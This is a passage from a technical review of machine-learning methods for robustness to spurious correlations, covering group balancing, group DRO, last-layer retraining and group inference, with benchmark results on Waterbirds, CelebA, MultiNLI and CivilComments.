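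LaBonte and colleagues tested a compromise in which they discarded data until the classes had a milder imbalance, such as 2 to 1, and then sampled the classes equally often. This had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain class subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). They also found that larger pretrained models usually had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable form of class balancing.

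The choice between removing and repeating data matters for group balancing too. Hill and colleagues found that it greatly affected worst-group accuracy in a more recent image network but barely changed average accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that oversampling a synthetic version of Waterbirds to equal group sizes gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, compared with 37.6% on the original mix. For undersampling, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average over the groups of 77.7%. At least one of these figures is wrong, because an average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

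### How balancing can fail with unlimited data

Balancing the groups makes the label and the labelled attribute statistically independent in the training data, but the attribute can still be useful for prediction. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, built four tasks with different causal structures to show when balancing works.

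Three of the tasks use handwritten digits, where the model has to tell small digits from large ones and coloured noise at the top of the image is the spurious feature. In the other task, the model predicts from a review's text whether readers found it helpful, and altered common words such as "thexxxx" are the spurious feature. These are the results on test data where the attribute is independent of the label:

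| Task and training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only classes balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, label and attribute balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second spurious feature, balanced on the first | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with colour affected by the label, balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

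Balancing works well in the plain digits task because the digit's shape depends only on the label and the colour depends only on the attribute. When a second cue, a green cross in one of two corners, also correlates with the label, the network can still use the cross after the data are balanced on the noise colour.

The result in the last row has a different cause. The noise takes its first colour only when the label and the attribute are both 0, and its second colour otherwise. The first colour therefore guarantees that the label is 0, even if the label and attribute are independent. If all four groups are equally common, a classifier that uses only the colour is right 75% of the time in training. In the test data the colour does not predict the label, and the network misclassified every example in one group.

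The reviews have a subtler problem, because the rating depends on both the text and a hidden factor that also determines which words are altered. Suppose this factor tends to raise ratings. A review that has it but still gets a low rating probably has an especially unhelpful text. Balancing increases the share of such reviews, which creates a new link between the altered words and the quality of the text. A penalty that forces the predictions to be independent of the altered words then also removes useful information about the text. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment, models trained with this penalty on balanced data were less accurate than models trained with it on the original data.

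On a balanced sample of 4,096 CelebA images, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, and to 72.6% with a pretrained network. It remained well below the average of 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute is correlated with hair colour.

Group DRO should share most of these weaknesses, because it too can only change the weights of the groups it is given. In the last digits task, reweighting groups defined by the label and the hidden attribute cannot change the fixed rule that produces the colour.

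The chosen groups can also be the wrong ones. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested group DRO and group reweighting with 15 ways of forming groups on four image and text datasets. In its chest X-ray task, having a pacemaker matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies on pacemakers is therefore less accurate for the latter, so sex seems like the natural way to group patients.

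But no weighting of the two sexes can bring the agreement below 80%, and it is 50% in the unbiased test data. Weighting groups that combine diagnosis and pacemaker can bring it to 50%. Across the experiments, some groupings did much better than ERM and others did worse. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap in accuracy between two groups is not enough reason to train on those groups. This applies to both methods, so in these cases choosing suitable groups comes before choosing an objective.

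### Which kinds of shift the methods help with

The four standard benchmarks are a narrow sample of problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Each method got 16 random settings per dataset, and they retrained the best one with three random seeds. They distinguish four kinds of shift:

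- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are rare in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are rare in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test data contain attribute values that are missing from training.

Without attribute labels, the methods consistently improved on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and tended to do worse than ERM when attribute values were absent from the training data.

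Group labels are unavailable in this setting, so Yang and colleagues applied group DRO to the classes instead. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5%, compared with 64.3% for sampling the classes equally and 59.9% for ERM, so the group DRO objective added almost nothing to class balancing. Much of both methods' gain over ERM came from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset on which ERM scored 41.7% and the other two scored over 74%. Without CheXpert, group DRO's lead over ERM falls from 4.6 points to about 2.

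On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, group DRO scored 64.1% and ERM 66.4%. The large lead that Idrissi and colleagues found for group DRO on MultiNLI depends on labels for the negation words as well as on the objective. Yang and colleagues report that group DRO improved greatly when it had attribute labels in training, while methods that ignore attributes did not.

They also studied which part of the network benefits from balancing. Balancing only the final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. Balancing only the feature training had almost no effect on either, but it added 1.1 points for attribute imbalance, where balancing the classifier didn't help.

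Their results on model selection weaken the earlier warning about unlabelled validation data. On six datasets, using overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points. Using worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 1.8 points on average, though by 5.0 on CelebA. Much of the loss that Idrissi and colleagues measured may therefore come from selecting by average accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues also found that selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three of their datasets.

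Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. For example, a diagnostic model that finds more of the sick patients in a rare group may also raise more false alarms.

### Comparisons since 2025

Pan and colleagues recently trained models on 343 mixes of four groups for each of several datasets and found that many unequal mixes matched or beat the equal one. In their theoretical model, the equal mix has an average group accuracy of 92.1%, and about a tenth of the mixes they sampled reach at least 91.8%. Data collectors may therefore need fewer rare examples than full balance requires. The result also makes it less surprising that group DRO, which settles on unequal weights, often performs about as well as balancing.

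In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data where one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The groups were defined by an attribute alone, such as a patient's age. On one set of chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On skin images, accuracy for one data source was almost 10% lower when that source was missing from the fine-tuning data. Neither the group's rarity nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted the effect.

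Their explanation is that balance matters more when the pretrained model represents the groups differently. They prove one direction of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained. If the two groups' features have nearly the same distribution within each class, changing the mix of groups can't affect either group's accuracy much. This would also limit what group DRO can gain by giving more weight to a group with high loss. The loss may be high because the group's examples are harder, and more weight doesn't make them easier.

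Direct tests of the group DRO objective have had mixed results. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which studies models that assign codes and sub-codes, standard group-robust training lowered the average group loss, but it also lowered the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 2.1 and 1.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version with more stable weights raised both scores by 1.1 points. It is also hard to improve on rebalancing with other specialised methods. In one test in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), only one of the methods combined with rebalancing clearly beat rebalancing alone.

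Group DRO may have more of an advantage when the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender used 800 training images, with only 8 in the smallest group, so a balanced subset of the four groups could contain at most 32 images, while group DRO could learn from all 800. Group DRO generally did better than balanced last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer, but it took longer. Each smallest group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

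## Does standard training already learn the right features?

Standard training (ERM) mostly learns the right features on the usual benchmarks. A pretrained network fine-tuned with ERM on Waterbirds or CelebA encodes the bird or the hair colour well enough to classify the rare groups, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background or to gender. Refitting only that layer on a small balanced dataset brings worst-group accuracy close to that of group DRO. Refitting works much less well if the network started from random weights and had little training data, or if the spurious feature was almost perfectly reliable in training.

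### Refitting the last layer

We can split a classification network into two parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the ResNet-50 network usually used for Waterbirds. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which corrects only the last layer:

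1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out data with group labels, take every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Run these examples through the frozen network and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights.

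On Waterbirds, each balanced sample has only 532 images, 133 per group. The regression has about four times as many features as images, so it can easily overfit. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. Its strength is the only DFR setting they tuned on held-out data.

They also tried taking the balanced sample from the training set. These are the worst-group accuracies:

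| Benchmark | ERM | DFR, held-out data | DFR, training data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |

With held-out data, DFR beats group DRO or comes within about a point of it on every benchmark except MultiNLI. Unlike group DRO, it needs group labels only for the held-out set. But it lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

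DFR's gain over ERM would be smaller against a well-tuned baseline. It leads Idrissi and colleagues' ERM results by only seven to nine points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

DFR probably does worse on training data because the network has already memorised the rare examples, which makes their features unusually easy to separate. In another experiment that supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of step 1 and used them only to refit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was then 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, well above the results in the "training data" column. The refit had raised the CelebA score from 21.7%, so the network's features were already good enough for 89.0%, even though ERM had trained it without any blond men.

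### Is the last layer the cause?

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the standard mix had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without the minority groups scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey images scored 95.5% on the grey test images, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

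The network's score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". On a grey background, only the bird's 2 points count, so the network predicts "waterbird". A new last layer can reduce the background's contribution without changing the bird's.

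In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found a similar separation inside small networks trained on synthetic data. Some neurons computed the core feature and others computed the spurious one, and retraining the last layer mainly reduced the weights on the spurious neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also found separate subnetworks in their XOR model when the minority share stayed fixed.

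However, the last layer does not account for all of the damage. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some layers of a network on clean data, where the spurious feature did not predict the label, and the others on skewed data, where it predicted the label more than 99% of the time.

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 network had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, both measured on clean test images. Training only the last layer on clean data closed 67% of this gap, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. Across four architectures and three datasets, it closed between 67% and 88% of the gap. The rest of the gap came from earlier layers, whose features had lost some information about the core feature.

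In the opposite combination, where the earlier layers learned from clean data and only the last layer from skewed data, the Waterbirds networks did almost as well as fully clean ones. On CelebA, the skewed last layer caused at most 17.5% of the gap. A last layer trained on skewed data therefore does most of its harm when the earlier layers have also learned to represent the spurious feature strongly. Repairing the last layer takes little compute, but the problem starts in the earlier layers.

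### Does group DRO learn better features?

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used DFR to compare the features that different training methods learn. If group DRO learns better features than ERM, it should keep its lead after both networks get a new last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with early stopping for group DRO. FMOW is a set of satellite images grouped by world region.

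| Benchmark | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Group DRO's average lead falls from 19.1 points to 0.1. A new last layer improved the best group DRO networks only on FMOW, where the held-out images are closer in date to the test images than the training images are. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by finding better weights for the last layer. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results from balancing the classifier and the feature training separately.

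The evidence is weakest for MultiNLI. Group DRO scored only 73.5% here, compared with about 78% in earlier experiments. With the same type of language model, refitting ERM's last layer has reached at most 74.7%. The stronger group DRO networks from those earlier experiments may have learned better features. They may also have had a better last layer, since they trained on the full training set with group labels, while a balanced sample of the validation set contains only 3,678 examples. Refitting the last layer of one of those networks would help settle the question.

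The results also help explain why group DRO needs strong regularisation. On CelebA, ERM had its lowest worst-group accuracy without a weight penalty, about five points below the best setting. When the last layer was retrained, the model trained without a penalty had the highest worst-group accuracy. Strong penalties and early stopping seem to help mainly by changing how the last layer uses the features.

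However, ERM's features are not the best possible. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that DFR worked better on a network trained with spectral decoupling, a loss designed to improve features under spurious correlations. Other training objectives may therefore improve the features, even though group DRO does not improve them much.

### Pretraining matters more than the objective

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. Networks with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. ConvNeXt Large, a more modern network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best, reaching 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

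The choice of model made a large difference on MultiNLI too, even without a new last layer:

| Pretrained language model | ERM | ERM, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2% | 84.8% |

Plain ERM with DeBERTa-Base scores higher than group DRO with BERT-Base, which reached roughly 78%. Changing the pretrained model raised the score more than changing the objective did, and it required no group labels.

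How much of the core feature a model learns in pretraining depends on the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only its last layer, without training on the Waterbirds training set, and it reached 88.2% on Waterbirds. A version of ConvNeXt Large scored 94.0% in the same test and 94.3% after fine-tuning. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a training method learns good features.

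On MultiNLI, by contrast, fitting a last layer to BERT-Base before any training on the task gave 37.4%, barely better than guessing among three classes, compared with 73.8% after training. CelebA lies in between, with Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 scoring 73.1% without fine-tuning and 88.3% with it. On both datasets, standard training taught the network a good deal about the core feature despite the spurious correlation.

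### Why retraining on unbalanced data seemed to help

DFR needs group labels for the held-out set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked whether that set has to be balanced. They retrained the last layer on half of each benchmark's validation set, using different kinds of balancing:

| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
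|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (class-balanced ERM) | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Unbalanced data | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced groups (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes worked about as well as balancing the groups on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but much worse on CelebA and MultiNLI. In another experiment, some of the worst-group examples in a balanced sample were replaced with other examples of the same class. Keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave, on average, 67% of the improvement over ERM.

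LaBonte and colleagues next split the data at random, trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data, although it fell on MultiNLI. They called this a "free lunch" because it used no extra data or labels. They could not explain the gain, since both parts had the same group imbalance.

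Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of training examples in a class shrink towards their average. The majority group would dominate this average, and so the last layer. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining the last layer on them might approach the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary can be best for the worst group under the conditions Chaudhuri and colleagues studied.

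The experiments did not support this explanation. Under neural collapse, the spread of features within classes should approach zero relative to the spread between them. Hill and colleagues found that it did not on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layer was still some way from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin in the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds, close to zero on CivilComments and never above 0.53.

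They then tested group balance directly by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class across five levels from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets. They kept the classes balanced and the total amount of data in each stage fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the held-out examples.

Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set was less balanced. The worst-group accuracies of the retrained and ERM networks were also strongly correlated. Averaged over the five held-out ratios, the correlation was 0.997 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five values was only 0.35. But the balance of the training set could also make both accuracies rise and fall together, so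 the comparison of better- and worse-balanced held-out sets is stronger evidence than the correlations.

Retraining on held-out data with the benchmarks' original group proportions and no class balancing gave a similar result. Worst-group accuracy either fell or changed by less than one standard deviation.

Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier "free lunch" on CelebA and CivilComments mainly to a weak baseline. ERM training had sampled the rare class more often, which can reduce worst-group accuracy when training is long. Retraining the last layer with balanced classes reversed this drop and usually reached about the same accuracy as ERM with the best form of class balancing. A few combinations did slightly better, so the choice of held-out examples may also matter.

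For Waterbirds, they point to the better-balanced validation set, which accounts for the 92.6% in the table and for the gain from supposedly unbalanced data. It doesn't explain the improvement LaBonte and colleagues also reported when both parts came from the training set.

### When there is no good core feature to recover

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9%, compared with 92.9% after pretraining. On CelebA, it reached 85.0%, only 3.3 points less than with pretraining. Pretraining probably made less difference on CelebA because CelebA has more than 30 times as many training images as Waterbirds.

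Text models can fail in the same way even with plenty of training examples. When Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MultiNLI from random weights, DFR reached 45.4%, compared with 73.8% from pretrained weights. The same features detected negation words, the spurious feature, with a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, so the network had encoded that feature well but the meaning of the sentences poorly.

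Kirichenko and colleagues tested what happens when the core feature is too hard to learn, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a 0 or a 1 and was the spurious feature. The bottom half was the core feature, drawn from another pair of digits, two kinds of clothing, or cars and trucks. They trained small networks from random weights.

When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three core features. Refitting the last layer raised it to about 99% when the core feature was another pair of digits. When the core feature was cars and trucks, refitting did no better than a control network trained on the top digits alone, whose features separated cars from trucks only 61.4% of the time. The correlation was the same in both cases, so the results differed because of the difficulty of the core feature.

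Refitting gave a high accuracy on the clothing images, but the control also reached 92.1%. General features for recognising digits were enough to separate the clothes, so the high accuracy does not show that ERM had learned anything from the bottom half.

**A spurious feature that is too dominant.** The result for cars and trucks changed when 1% of the training images broke the correlation. The refitted network then came close to the accuracy of one trained on the photographs alone. A version of Colored MNIST with five classes and correct labels shows how features deteriorate as exceptions become rare. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group accuracies:

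| Training digits in their class's usual colour | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Training without any spurious correlation gave 94.5%. At a correlation of 95%, ERM already predicted poorly on the worst group, but its features were only slightly worse. The features became clearly worse only when there were almost no examples that broke the correlation.

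Whether a network learns the core feature also depends on how long it trains. On synthetic data, Qiu and colleagues found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited data, the networks eventually learned it even at a correlation of 99%, but when data was limited, slower learning was associated with worse final performance.

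Even if DFR performs poorly, the network may have encoded the core feature in earlier layers and lost it before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Last-layer retraining can also leave much of the bias in a large, well-trained network. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

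## What happens when the groups are not labelled?

Several methods guess which training examples belong to the rare groups, then train as if the guesses were labels. On the standard benchmarks, these methods can recover most of group DRO's advantage over ERM, but usually only if someone tunes them on validation data with group labels. Every such guess relies on an assumption about which feature is spurious, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot show whether it is true.

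### Using a first model's mistakes

A network that stops training early tends to get the rare groups wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a method with three steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of steps.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model with ERM on data that contain each listed example k times and every other example once.

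The table applies the method to 100 invented pictures of cows and camels. The first model relies mostly on the background, so it misclassifies four of the five pictures in each rare group. It also misclassifies one blurred picture in each common group. The last three columns show how many pictures the second model would train on.

| Group | Pictures | Errors | k = 5 | k = 14 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
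| Cows on grass | 45 | 1 | 49 | 58 | 74 |
| Cows on sand | 5 | 4 | 21 | 57 | 121 |
| Camels on sand | 45 | 1 | 49 | 58 | 74 |
| Camels on grass | 5 | 4 | 21 | 57 | 121 |
| **Background predicts the label** | **90%** | | **70%** | **50%** | **38%** |

With k = 14, the background does not help predict the label, so the second model has to use the animal. With k = 30, the correlation is reversed, and a model could score 62% by predicting "camel" whenever the background is grass.

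The length of the first training run matters too. If the first model fits every picture, the list is empty and the second run is plain ERM. If it has learned nothing and gets half of each group wrong, the copies leave the proportions unchanged. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the first model for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse ones with much shorter or longer runs. Wrong labels also cause trouble, because a cow labelled "camel" will probably end up on the list and appear k times.

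Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. Liu and colleagues describe the first network's loss as (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, that factor is 0.93 for an easy example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for a hard one with p = 0.1. This weighting emphasises easy examples, which makes the first network more biased than an ERM network.

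The second network weights each example by L₁/(L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the first and second networks' cross-entropy losses on it. While the second network still gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the easy example above has a weight of 0.13 and the hard one 0.77.

Liu and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracy of both methods with ERM and group DRO:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
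|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (true group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But its lead over Idrissi and colleagues' better-tuned ERM would be 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on CelebA.

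The list of errors is a rough guide to the rare groups. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the list. From Liu and colleagues' figures, about half of the list must have been waterbirds on water, a common group in which the background matches the bird. The first model probably missed these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them, so Just Train Twice works partly by balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, where it gained least over ERM, the list must have covered about 30% of the training data, and only 2.2% of the list came from the worst group.

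### Tuning still needs group labels

Neither method uses group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, the worst-group scores collapsed:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
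|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' test, in which methods with group labels in training also lost accuracy without them in validation.

The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993. Somebody must already know which attribute to label, however, and this is the harder requirement to meet.

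### Searching for environments

Environment inference tries to find the environments that IRM needs in pooled data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from a network trained with ERM. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) states that the aim is to "find environments that maximally violate the invariant learning principle". The search gives each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to maximise the invariance penalty on the ERM network. A method such as IRM then trains on the resulting environments.

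If the ERM network for Colored MNIST uses only colour, the penalty is largest when one environment contains all the examples where colour matches the label and the other contains the rest. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. The digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both, because the label flips are independent of the colour swaps. IRM can therefore learn to use the digit instead of colour.

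### Two stories that fit the same data

Environment inference succeeds in this example because the ERM network relies on the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that the training data cannot confirm this. They give two accounts of how the pooled Colored MNIST data could have arisen:

- **Colour is spurious.** The digit is right 75% of the time in both environments, and colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
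- **The digit is spurious.** Colour is right 85% of the time in both environments, and the digit is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Both accounts produce the same pooled data, down to how often both cues are right, so a method given only images and labels cannot tell the accounts apart.

Lin and colleagues built a dataset for the second account and tested the same methods on both. In each test environment, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time.

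| Method | Test accuracy, colour spurious | Test accuracy, digit spurious |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference matches IRM on the first dataset and fails on the second, where it rejects the core feature. Only IRM with the true environment labels does well on both. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever pooled data contain a spurious feature, a different choice of core and spurious features could have generated the same data. A method that uses only the pooled data can still identify the core feature in practice, but only if its built-in assumption suits the dataset.

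### Information that can break the tie

Environment labels are one solution. Lin and colleagues show that other information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, can also work under two conditions:

1. Once the core features are known, the extra information does not help to predict the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some way of splitting the data by the extra information changes how that feature relates to the label.

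ZIN also searches for the split with the largest invariance penalty, but the split can depend only on the extra information. Environment inference has no such limit, so it could also group all the examples where the digit matches the label into one environment, which would make the digit look unstable.

In one simulation, the core feature matched the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). ERM reached 57.3% and environment inference 16.8%. The core feature was the better predictor overall, so the ERM network probably relied on it, and environment inference then treated it as the spurious one.

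The choice of extra information matters. Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data and tested on Africa, which was absent from the training data. Accuracy there was 66.1% when they used location as the extra information and 62.5% when they used climate. They point out that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. Environment inference reached 64.8% without any extra information, so its assumption may have held for this task.

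### When the shortcut is learned late

SPARE is one method that infers groups. Most such methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature early. As part of a study of more than 5,000 trained models, Joshi and colleagues tested this assumption on the two versions of SpuCoSun, which differ in how quickly a network learns the spurious feature.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, learned early | Worst-group accuracy, learned later |
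|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Environment inference | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing (true labels) | 64.4% | 69.9% |

When the network learned the spurious feature early, inferring the groups worked almost as well as balancing the true groups. When it learned the feature later, Just Train Twice scored 14 points below balancing, SPARE almost 8 and environment inference 4, though all three still beat ERM by more than 26 points.

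Joshi and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels. They found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. They also suggest tuning these methods by checking the quality of the inferred groups directly instead of training a final model for every setting, which cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 100.

### How a few wrong labels spoil a rare group

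Even a small error rate can mislabel much of a rare group. If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds are wrong, about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the correct label, but about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are also labelled "land". About half of the images labelled as waterbirds on land are therefore wrong. The same happens with landbirds on water, where about 175 images are labelled correctly and another 175 are landbirds on land mislabelled "water".

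If someone balances the four groups using these labels, the background still matches the bird about 75% of the time, down from 95% originally. Balancing should reduce this to 50%.

### Scarce data and inferred labels together

Delzer and Bender combined the main difficulties in one study: little data, very strong correlations and missing group labels. They used five image tasks, each with one spurious feature:

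- **Squares:** whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- **Smiling:** whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark.
- **Blond:** whether a celebrity is blond, with gender.
- **Camelyon17:** whether a tissue image shows cancer, with the colour cast of two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** how mature an ovarian follicle is, with its size.

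The first four tasks each have 800 training and 200 validation images, and each comes in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 98 to 2 and the other is split evenly. Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural correlation.

For each task, Delzer and Bender trained one network with ERM from random weights, then applied every correction method to that network. Group DRO is normally used from the start of training. Here it began with a network that had usually memorised the rare training examples, so the loss on those examples was already close to zero and group DRO had little to correct. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well group DRO works in normal use.

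DFR had a similar handicap. To keep the comparison equal, it refitted the last layer on 32 training images instead of held-out data, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly already. DFR did well on Follicles, possibly because it had 372 images there and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

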